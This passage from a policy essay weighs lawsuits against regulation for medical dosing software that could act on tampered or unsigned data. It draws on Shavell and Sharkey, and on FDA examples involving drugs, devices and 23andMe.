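A regulator could require every dosing tool to reject unsigned results. The vendor that expects to pay 15% of the loss and the start-up that can't pay for an injury would then have to buy the check. Shavell considers regulation most useful when companies lack the money to pay for the harm they cause or when victims may not know who harmed them. Both conditions often apply to corrupted inputs. For example, a patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner may never suspect that the data feed was at fault.

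Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. A patient whose $50,000 claim would cost $80,000 to pursue will probably drop it, so the vendor has no financial reason to prevent injuries that small. By contrast, an inspector could test in an afternoon whether a tool accepts an unsigned result.

But regulators often know less than companies about risks and costs. Suppose a smaller vendor has a tenth as many customers and a tenth of the risk, so the same check prevents only $60,000 of expected harm a year. If the check still costs $400,000, requiring it wastes money and may drive a useful tool off the market. Strict liability would leave the decision to the vendor, which knows its own costs. Similarly, in Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones can push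 the supplier out. Standards can also become outdated. For example, a rule based on digital signatures would not address poisoned training data.

Lawsuits and regulation can work together. Sharkey argues that lawsuits are especially useful while a technology is too new for regulators to know what to require. In the altered-result case, the patient's lawyers might learn through discovery that the vendor had considered checking signatures but rejected the idea as too expensive. The FDA could use that information to write a requirement for all dosing tools. Patients injured later could then cite the requirement as the specific standard that earlier plaintiffs lacked.

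Sharkey models this feedback loop on prescription drugs. Clinical trials can't reveal every danger, and doctors learn more once many different patients take a drug. Under Sharkey's approach, a manufacturer that discovers a new risk should take the evidence to the FDA, which can decide whether to change the warning or the approved use. If the manufacturer withholds the evidence, patients should be able to sue, and the company would not be able to use federal approval as a defense. A vendor that learned of tampered results would then have a legal reason to report them, which would counteract the incentive to stay silent.

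Regulation also affects lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found that suits over devices with full FDA approval declined after the *Riegel* decision restricted them in 2008. Their finding about public injury reports is another example, since patients' lawyers search those reports for possible cases. A regulator that published reports of corrupted data would make lawsuits more likely, and the lawsuits could uncover details the regulator had missed.

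The main weakness of this process is that it is slow. The cybersecurity lawyer Jim Dempsey, whom Sharkey quotes, objects that judges develop rules gradually and often inconsistently, while the threat to software is urgent. Private settlements slow the process further because they can prevent regulators from seeing what the lawyers learned. Sharkey replies that Dempsey overlooks the information that lawsuits bring out, and also warns regulators against waiting too long. The FDA was slow to regulate genetic tests sold directly to consumers, and by the time it acted, the testing company 23andMe had built a large private database of genetic information.

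Regulators may not need to wait for lawsuits to act on signature checks. The 2018 demonstration at Black Hat showed the danger, and FDA guidance already recommends verifying incoming data. Regulators would probably learn more from lawsuits over poisoned models, because a vendor's training records may be the only evidence of what went wrong.
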